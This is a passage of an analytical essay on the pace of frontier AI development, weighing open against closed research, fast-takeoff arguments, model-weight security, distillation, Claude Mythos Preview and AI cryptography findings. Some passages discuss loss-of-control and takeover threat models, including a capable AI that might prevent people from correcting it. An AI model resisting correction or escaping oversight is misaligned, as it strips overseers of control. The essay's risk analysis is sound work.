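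Amodei asked for more time than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He said that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026. He wanted companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe and have outsiders confirm it, but he did not propose that they stop training. Altman replied that he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

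Even one year is longer than any of the gaps estimated above, and the gaps between closed rivals are even smaller, so Amodei's plan depends on other developers slowing down too. He proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate first, with help from their governments, and that those governments then seek an agreement with China. Until they reach one, he wrote, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

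A leading developer in a close race can still slow down somewhat. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for safety, and in November 2026 he disclosed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This doesn't show that a developer could take the six months in Bostrom's example.

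A longer lead might not produce a longer pause, either. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and she concluded that in practice it seemed to be "the further the better". Tests consistently put Chinese models months behind, but people still worry that China's electricity, data or engineers will soon put it in front. In the race model, too, a leader chooses its precautions based on how far ahead it thinks it is. If fear always makes that lead look too short, keeping methods secret could lengthen it without making anyone more careful.

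If the leaders paused, developers that depend on copying closed models would have less to copy and might slow down too. The leaders would then lose less of their lead than the measured gap implies. Developers that do their own research would keep going. According to the essay that criticised *AI 2027*, a slowdown could then reduce the risk of losing control inside the leading companies while increasing the risk of misuse outside them. Open-weight models would keep improving, and the world would wait longer for the more advanced AI that might defend against them.

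## A sudden advance by one organisation when methods are open

Developers stay within a few months of each other only while they all improve at a similar pace. On the sudden open route, one organisation makes a large jump in capability while its rivals know most or all of its methods. The dangers differ depending on whether it publishes the decisive idea or keeps it secret. In both cases, much depends on what else a rival would need to repeat the jump.

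### One missing idea helps small groups

If AI research is completely closed, each developer has to make every discovery for itself, which gives large organisations a big advantage. If research is open, everyone starts from the same published ideas, and a small group can win by adding the last one. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose *k* ideas are missing, and each researcher finds any particular one of them at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that *n* researchers who work together for *y* years find all the missing ideas is:

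(1 − e^(−*r* × *n* × *y*))ᵏ

Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. Bostrom gave only the formula, so the numbers used here to illustrate it are invented. Let *r* be 0.01 and let everyone work for five years. A lone researcher would then need a century on average to find a given idea.

| Missing ideas | Chance for one researcher | Chance for a group of ten | How many times likelier the group is to succeed |
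|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 39% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.24% | 15% | 65 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 6.1% | 525 |

If one idea is missing, the group's advantage over a lone researcher is roughly proportional to its size. The advantage is far larger if three are missing, because the lone researcher has to be lucky three times. Publishing two of the three ideas removes most of that advantage.

The effect is just as strong in a race between big and small organisations. One laboratory with 1,000 researchers might compete against a hundred separate groups of ten. If they all lack the same single idea, each researcher is equally likely to find it first, so one of the small groups wins half the time. If three ideas are missing and nobody shares, the big laboratory wins more than 99% of the time.

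The model also gives an estimate of how long the winner stays ahead if it keeps its idea private. A thousand rival researchers who lack only that idea would find it after about five weeks on average, while a hundred would take a year. So openness makes a small winner more likely but shortens its lead. If takeoff is slow, a five-week lead gives the winner little more advantage than a good product launch would. In Alexander's example of a fast takeoff, a system went from the intelligence of a cow to beyond human scientists in a month, so a five-week lead would be long enough for the winner to get that far before its rivals found the idea.

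Bostrom applied this reasoning to a world with a hardware overhang, where there is already plenty of computing power for a powerful AI and only the method is missing. If computing power is scarce instead, sharing ideas favours whoever has the most of it, usually rich companies and governments. He thought a small group was much more likely to make a decisive discovery than to gain control of most of the world's computing power. In 2016 he did not know whether methods or computing power would be scarce, so he could not say whether openness would strengthen or weaken the people who already hold power.

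The evidence since then favours chips. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, more than most groups of ten can afford. An idea that made training far cheaper would let them compete again. But chips also help in finding ideas, because *n* in Bostrom's formula could include AI researchers as well as people. A company that can run thousands of AI researchers would have a much better chance of finding the missing idea, even if it employed few humans.

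### If the organisation publishes its advance

Alexander's objection to OpenAI in 2015 was about a developer that publishes everything. His stories of the home-made atomic bomb and of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, both on Slate Star Codex, make the same argument:

1. Once researchers know the basic principles, an AI may go from modest to superhuman abilities very quickly.
2. Making such an AI safe is hard, and takes longer than building an unsafe one.
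3. Anyone with a copy of the design can build the AI cheaply.
4. At least one of those people won't wait for the safety work.
5. So if a careful developer publishes its design before it has finished that work, somebody careless will build the AI first.

Alexander based the first premise mainly on evolution. He wrote that it took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suspected that crude limits hold human intelligence back, such as the size of head that can fit through a birth canal. Computers have no such limit, so once researchers had built something like a cow's intelligence, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and go far beyond it by multiplying that number by ten.

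To support the second premise, he pointed out that Google Maps has a simple job, years of work by excellent engineers and tens of millions of users, and still sometimes sends drivers towards a cliff. Google can correct the program, but a much more capable AI might prevent people from correcting it. Tests on a weak version would also reveal little about a superhuman one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble. Dr. Good therefore needs time to work slowly through the stages in between, and he loses that time when he publishes.

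The conclusion depends on both premises. If takeoff is slow, people can see the careless developer's early failures and respond before its systems become overwhelming. If control is easy, Dr. Amoral gets an AI that obeys him, and the danger is misuse instead of loss of control. Alexander accepted that when progress is slow and control is easy, openness has the benefit of preventing any single owner from using AI to gain too much power.

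He doubted that this benefit was worth the risk. Governments had threatened to break up Microsoft when it became too powerful, and the United States mostly failed to exploit its few years as the only country with nuclear weapons. He thought a company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to notice, and such a fast takeoff would make giving everyone the design even more dangerous. These examples are weaker when a government owns the AI, since no higher authority can break it up.

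Ilya Sutskever used similar reasoning in 2016 to argue that OpenAI should become less open over time. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it attracted staff.

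Sutskever mentioned hardware as a condition, while Dr. Amoral in Alexander's parable already has a supercomputer. If an overwhelming amount of hardware is needed, very few people could do what Dr. Amoral does.

Sutskever's plan also requires a developer to know when to stop sharing. In Bostrom's model, a laboratory that publishes two of three missing ideas and keeps the third has already given its rivals most of what they needed, perhaps without knowing that only three were missing. This is less of a problem when progress comes in small steps, because developers can see powerful AI approaching. Before a sudden jump, a laboratory may publish one last idea that seems harmless but lets everyone else make the jump too.

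### What others need in order to copy it

Hibbard replied to Alexander in March 2016, disputing that anyone could download the plans and switch on a superintelligence. He thought the enormous computing power that the first human-level AI would need also made a fast takeoff unlikely. He reasoned that the winner of the race would already be using vast resources efficiently, so it could not suddenly multiply its resources or its efficiency.

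He replied to Alexander's idea of multiplying the number of neurons by ten. In mammals, a signal must cross about 2.6 connections to get from one side of the brain's network to the other, even if the brain is ten thousand times larger than the smallest ones. Larger brains manage this by giving each neuron more connections. If the neurons were wired at random, ten times as many of them would need about 24 times as many connections to keep the distance the same. An AI that worked this way would need disproportionately more resources as it grew. However, artificial networks don't have to copy the wiring of brains.

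As a second defence, Hibbard believed that governments could find secret AI projects, with help from AI, and that an outraged public would make them shut the projects down. His first claim is still partly right, because the data centres that train leading models are far too big to hide. But outsiders can see a data centre without knowing what a company is training there. A government may also be unable to stop a project in another country, or may be running the project itself.

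Alexander has since accepted much of the point about computing power. He writes in his 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten that the present situation is less frightening than the one he imagined in 2015, because people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it.

How much protection this gives depends on what an outsider needs.

| What others need | Who could have the new capability | How long the lead lasts |
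|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | Until people have downloaded it |
| The idea | Anyone with ordinary research computers | Until somebody has understood it and written the code |
| The idea and a large data centre | A few companies and governments | Until one of them has trained its own model, which takes weeks or months |

Alexander's 2015 argument is strongest when knowing the idea is enough to copy the advance. The careful developer then can't publish the idea safely, and keeping it secret helps only until somebody else thinks of it. When copying also takes a large data centre, publishing the idea helps only a handful of rivals, and governments know whom to watch. That mostly removes Bostrom's worry about a small unknown group, but not his worry about a close race, because the few organisations that can copy the advance are the leader's nearest competitors.

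Publishing a model's weights removes this protection, however expensive the model was to train, because others then only have to pay the much lower cost of running it. Hibbard's reply is therefore a much stronger argument for sharing methods than for releasing a powerful system's weights.

Alexander's reassurance also depends on closed models staying ahead. He thinks open weights add little to the danger of an AI takeover because closed models lead by about six months. If the closed models were safe, they could warn people about the dangerous open ones, help prepare for them and still have the advantage afterwards. On the sudden open route, the leading organisation publishes its own weights, so nobody has a stronger and safer system to fall back on.

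People can't improve on a downloaded model until the model itself is good at AI research. If someone released the weights of an AI that could do the work of a leading laboratory's staff, anyone with the chips to run it could use it to do that work. They would still need computing power for experiments, so a company or government with a large data centre but few good researchers might become a leading developer, while a hobbyist with one machine would not.

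The need for a data centre may not last, either. Asya Bergal, writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, described a situation in which very many people can build an unsafe AI of human-level generality before anyone can build a safe one. She drew on AI research at the time, in which large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. If a training run costs $500 million and the cost of repeating it falls by two thirds each year, then after four years it costs about $6 million, which many more groups can afford. If nobody has learned to build a safe version by then, the need for a large data centre will only have postponed Alexander's problem. Bergal also considered a case in which the safe AI comes first but can't protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

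### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

No open developer has yet made a jump of the size Alexander feared. The nearest cases are two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both seemed sudden to most people outside China, and their developers published the weights and an account of their training methods.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a sudden advance by how many years of earlier progress it equals. For AI as a whole, R1 and K3 score zero on this measure, because closed models had reached the same scores months earlier. The two models did abruptly change what people could get without a closed company's permission, and at what price.

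K3's jump in that sense was large. The Wire China (2026) reports that K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for web page and app design within a day of its launch on 16 July, becoming the first Chinese model to lead it. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came third on a test of practical tasks from 44 occupations, with a score of 1,687. Fable 5 scored 1,815, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,748, and Claude Opus 4.8 1,600. K3 cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, less than a third of the price of Fable 5.1.

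Moonshot attributed the gains partly to two changes in the network's design, one of which alters how information moves between its layers. It claimed that K3 made about 2.5 times better use of additional training resources than K2, its model from a year earlier. An improvement like this may be worth more to a rival than to the developer that publishes it. If Moonshot had one unit of computing power, a rival had two, and only Moonshot had the better method, Moonshot's training would be worth 2.5 units and the rival's two. If Moonshot then published the method and the rival adopted it, the rival's training would be worth five. In practice the leading closed companies may already have had equally good methods, but the example shows why a developer short of chips can lose its lead by sharing its ideas.

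The strongest companies had little reason to rush to copy either model, since they were already ahead. The clearest response to R1 came from developers that were behind. News Anyway says that R1's popularity pushed Moonshot's chatbot from third to seventh in China by monthly users, and that the company then turned to open models and launched K2 in July 2025. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, the following month.

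Publishing K3's methods did not quickly make all developers equally capable. In December, for instance, Amazon's Ergo still scored below Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, although Amazon had had K3's weights and technical report for several months. Amazon may not have tried to use them, but the gap is modest evidence that repeating an advance takes more than reading about it. That difficulty doesn't reduce the danger from people who simply run the model.

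Washington had reacted to R1 mainly with alarm, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The reaction to K3 was more threatening. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes the first week:

- Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's best model by distillation and suggested that it had evaded export controls on Nvidia's chips.
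- The Commerce Department was investigating the use of those chips by Moonshot and other Chinese companies.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.
- Officials were reportedly considering a ban or limits on foreign open models.

American business was divided. A group of 179 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July that a ban would act as "a tax on intelligence". The big companies' letter in favour of open weights followed two days later. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and a former adviser to Trump, suggested that the government could make regulated companies nervous about using Chinese models, for instance by warning that the models might have hidden weaknesses. He later said he was predicting this, not recommending it. David Sacks, another Trump adviser, called the idea "completely unacceptable". In China, Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech the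 day after K3's launch.

The dispute was mostly about trade and stolen technology, so it's a poor guide to how a government would react to a plainly dangerous model. But it shows how little a government can do after a foreign release. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) pointed out that an American ban would not stop anyone else from using K3, and would put American researchers at a disadvantage. The United States later made it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model, which works if that model is the dangerous one but comes too late if the jump has already happened.

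### Whether jumps are becoming likelier

AI Impacts found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in any technology. It had confirmed around five, and it saw no convincing reason to expect one near the arrival of human-level AI, although it considered the question open. One argument for expecting such a jump is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea, so discovering it would bring a large advance all at once. AI Impacts replied that people have discovered many simple things, few of which caused jumps.

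Ten years of progress is a high threshold, though. When the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed one, a jump worth one year of progress would be enough to disrupt the race. AI Impacts gives an example of a smaller jump, in computer chess in 2007, that was worth a little over five years.

Another argument is that AI will help to build better AI, which will help even more in building the next. AI Impacts noted that such feedback is common and rarely becomes fast enough to dominate anything. It said it would take the argument more seriously if measurements of the actual relationships pointed to very fast growth. By late 2026, researchers inside the companies were making such measurements, and they disagreed.

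The strongest evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so a year's worth of progress takes about seven months. The result surprised the researchers, who belong to the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

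They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Several methods led them to similar dates:

| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
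| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Most of these confirmations rely on information from the same company, so they aren't independent. The earliest date also moves later when the model has to match AI's smaller contribution in May as well as the one in November. The group doesn't have a record of underestimating AI, either. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

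By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole. The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of the changes. Staff handed 11.9% of changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed. For its assessment, the company also surveyed senior managers and specialists, but only 12 of them.

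Google DeepMind's index of model ability, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 a month after. This 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant, so it could be real or due to chance. It matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies' figures conflict less than their conclusions do. Google could also be behind Anthropic in using AI for research.

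Google's leaders have sounded more confident than the report. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was beginning to enter a cycle of self-improvement. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help a major factor in the quality and speed of its recent releases. Four versions of Gemini 4 came out between 13 October and 18 November. The report covered the first of them, so the later versions may have benefited more. But executives have a commercial reason to describe their products this way, and the four versions weren't necessarily four separate advances.

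In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a broader case against the fast forecasts. Most of them depend on tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could reliably complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less, so his evidence doesn't directly test METR's estimate. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate either, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

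The evidence supports some acceleration in at least one leading company, but how much is very uncertain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks METR is broadly right, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. All of this evidence concerns a gradual increase in speed rather than a sudden final idea, but the resulting advance could still seem sudden to everyone outside the company.

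Suppose a rival starts three months behind, and for the next year the leader works at twice the old pace while the rival continues at the old pace. The leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows to 15 months' worth. At the lowest speed in METR's range, the gap would be under seven months, and at the highest, 27 months. If the leader releases nothing during that year, the public will experience the whole difference at once when the leader next releases something.

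One organisation may already have made a sudden advance. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived, but that adding the company's unreleased models to the chart shows a continuing acceleration. Openness about capabilities would let outsiders see such an advance coming.

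Publishing the methods would do less to close this kind of gap than Bostrom's model implies. The leader's advantage would come from having an AI that does research and enough chips to run many copies of it, and a rival can't get either from a paper. Publishing the weights would give the AI to every rival with enough chips, and all of them could speed up together. The leader would then lose some of its lead just when it most needed time for safety work.

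A leader that wanted to stop its advance from spreading might not be able to. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the weights too. The advance would then spread as if it had been published, except that independent safety researchers would not have a copy.

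## Closed development: can dangerous methods be kept secret?

Developers on the closed route try to stop a dangerous advance from spreading at all. The argument for doing so runs:

1. Some methods would do great harm in the wrong hands.
2. Secrecy can keep them out of those hands long enough to matter.
3. People use the time gained to build defences.
4. So a developer that discovers such a method should withhold it.

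People can accept the case for closed development even if they expect secrets to get out eventually. Someone who finds a security flaw in software usually tells the developer privately and publishes only once a fix is ready. Closed development extends this practice to training methods and whole models.

The first premise is easier to accept for some secrets than for others. A new way to break a widely used code could hurt people as soon as a criminal had it and enough computers to run it, whereas a better training technique does no harm until somebody builds an AI with it. Still, such techniques are valuable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.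 They warn that a thief could gain years of progress at once, and that some techniques might make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

But using a training technique takes a large data centre, so the outsiders who could do most with one are rival governments, which are also the most capable thieves. Secrecy therefore works best against the people who could do least with the technique. The case for secrecy is stronger for model weights, because it keeps them from most criminals, and a government that steals a copy has its own reasons not to share it.

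### Four ways a secret gets out

| How secrecy ends | What others get | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or spying | Weights, code or documents, depending on what the thief reaches | Chips to run a stolen model, or a data centre to use a stolen technique |
| Insiders leaving or leaking | Mostly ideas and know-how, occasionally weights | The same |
| Distillation | The model's outputs | A fairly capable model of their own to train |
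| Independent rediscovery | The idea, without any help from the developer | Whatever it takes to use the idea |

**Theft.** Most discussion of protecting weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. The study defines five levels of protection and covers 38 kinds of attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is aimed at more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made its priority target.

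RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take five years to develop and install. About halfway through that period, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a company at that level can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but not espionage by a technically advanced state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not confirm it. Still, the rating fits RAND's forecast, and Anthropic responded that defending against state-backed attackers would take more investment.

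The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. If a developer limits the connection out of its data centre to one megabyte a second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes 18 days, and someone may notice in that time. At 100 megabytes a second, it takes just over four hours. RAND recommended physical limits of this kind, along with keeping all copies on a few closely watched systems. These measures don't protect ideas, which people can remember and pass on.

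In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that AI agents run by a security startup, Cathedral, had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. This is mildly good news for the security of weights, but less reassuring about ideas, because internal messages are one of the places where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to find them.

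**Insiders.** The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. Many leaks don't involve a spy, since an employee can give away an important technique in a conference talk or over dinner. Staff who move to another company without taking any files can still remember which experiments worked and which failed, and knowing the failures is just as useful.

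Some insiders take files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He avoided detection by Google's monitoring for about a year by pasting material into a note-taking app and turning the notes into new documents.

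Weights have leaked through people as well. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public forum. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. RAND counted one of these as a definite case of a leading model leaking irreversibly and the other as an arguable one. In both cases, the developer had given outsiders the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by offering access through a service.

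The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At their two highest levels of protection, companies would work in isolated, shielded buildings, vet staff to government standards, and restrict researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow the research and leave fewer people able to notice a mistake. If they cut a company's pace by a fifth, it would lose 2.4 months of progress each year relative to rivals without them, which could be most of its lead if it were only a few months ahead.

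**Distillation.** Anyone who buys access to a model can collect its outputs and train another model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many accounts to pass as ordinary customers. Some prompts asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes better training material than the answer alone. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

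Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to make distillation sound important. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much distillation improved the companies' models. A developer that trains on Claude's answers learns what Claude does in the situations it asked about. It doesn't get the weights or learn how Anthropic trained them, so it has to collect new answers for each new Claude model.

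Distillation also can't directly copy an ability that never appears in the outputs. If safeguards block every request for help with a biological weapon, the 16 million exchanges will contain no such help. This protects less against hacking, because a student model that improves at ordinary programming also improves at attacks. A developer can prevent distillation completely by keeping the model in-house, but then the model earns money only through what it contributes to the developer's own work.

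**Rediscovery.** Lastly, other people can discover a secret method independently, which its developer can't prevent even if nothing leaks. Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, offers two examples. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three academics in the United States published the same system four years later, and it became the basis of much of the internet's security. Secrecy lasted longer for differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974 and kept quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA). Academics didn't publish it until 1990.

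Secrecy kept a single mathematical idea from outsiders for four years in one case and about sixteen in the other. Each idea was rediscovered only when a gifted person became interested in the right problem. When an AI model makes the discovery, the delay probably depends more on how soon another developer has a model of similar ability and applies it to the same problem. Among the leading companies, that is now a matter of months.

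### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to what supporters of closed development want. The model could find and exploit security flaws without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Cisco, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

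The head start was short. By mid-July at the latest, the public could use a later model, Fable 5, and only the less restricted Mythos 5 stayed with partners. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers. Within five months, a second company had a model it considered too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI also chose to withhold, but Anthropic could not have ensured this.

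Partners used the time to look for flaws, and within weeks they had found more than 10,000 rated high or critical in severity. AI speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up installing the corrections, so part of what the partners gained was a long list of repairs to make.

In an open letter on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They still thought defenders could win, and described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help to fix weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). But the letter came more than four months after Glasswing began, and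 large technology companies, which were already the best defended, had this opportunity first. A hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but not in the same way when the flaw is in old software that no partner maintains.

Adding partners strengthens the third premise but weakens the second. If each of 200 organisations has a 0.5% chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63%. With ten organisations it would be about 5%, but ten organisations can't repair very much. Because partners used the model through Anthropic's service, a careless partner could let outsiders use it for a while but couldn't leak its weights, and Anthropic could cut off the account. This made the arrangement much safer than those through which Llama and the Mistral model leaked.

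Mythos Preview is decent evidence that withholding a model can work for a few months when the danger is in software and a small number of companies can fix much of that software. It provides little evidence about biology, where no group of partners could have fixed the flaws.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which an American standards body designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings,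 and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

All three premises look fairly strong here. Banks, governments and ordinary websites depend on this cryptography, so a practical attack would do enormous harm. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so a defence exists, but defenders lack the time to install it. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, though they had previously expected the move to take several years.

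The secret lasted for a while. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had been in talks since the summer. According to the article, at least three companies had made much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics, although Google, the third, had done so "to a lesser extent". They hadn't broken any encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

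By late November the secret was fraying, although most of the rumours concerned different work. Anthropic had also used unreleased models to study lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, and had shared drafts privately with several cryptographers and the government. A timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* shows how this came out:

- On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were sitting on cryptographic bombshells.
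- On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a kind of fingerprint, which would later prove that he had known the title without revealing it in the meantime.
- Nobody can run a hash backwards, but anyone can compute the fingerprints of guesses until one matches. Early on 30 November somebody found the title.
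- That evening Anthropic published the papers.

Specialists could tell from the title alone that the attack needed a quantum computer and roughly which kinds of lattice it applied to. The attack was harmless for now. It beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and a group of more than 20 cryptographers confirmed that it was far from breaking the current standards. The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that keeping the paper secret for weeks had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the people who speculated instead of waiting for the disclosure. Mowshowitz objected that many critics had concluded from the harmless paper that there was nothing else to worry about, and the NSA's warning two days later showed that there was.

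Telling people how to defend themselves also gives away part of the secret. The government and the companies urged everyone to leave the older systems for the post-quantum ones, and on 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older system. An adversary's mathematicians could reasonably infer which family of systems to attack, and that the attack was worth looking for. They still lacked the method, and finding it may be most of the work. But knowing that a solution exists is valuable, because mathematicians can spend years on a problem that has none.

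Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had replied to the calls for a slowdown the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. She supported careful disclosure, with time to assess and prepare for a weakness, but opposed slowing the research itself, because people come to trust a system when it survives open attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her view is common among cryptographers.

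OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser with approval, which is consistent with withholding their methods while defending their research. But her first point limits what withholding can do. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, within months of each other. They may not have found the same ones, and both reported to the same government, so their discoveries did no harm. A third laboratory might be in another country and report to nobody. If Goldwasser is right, the methods will stay secret only for a limited time, and because the companies can't know how long, the only sensible course is to use that time quickly.

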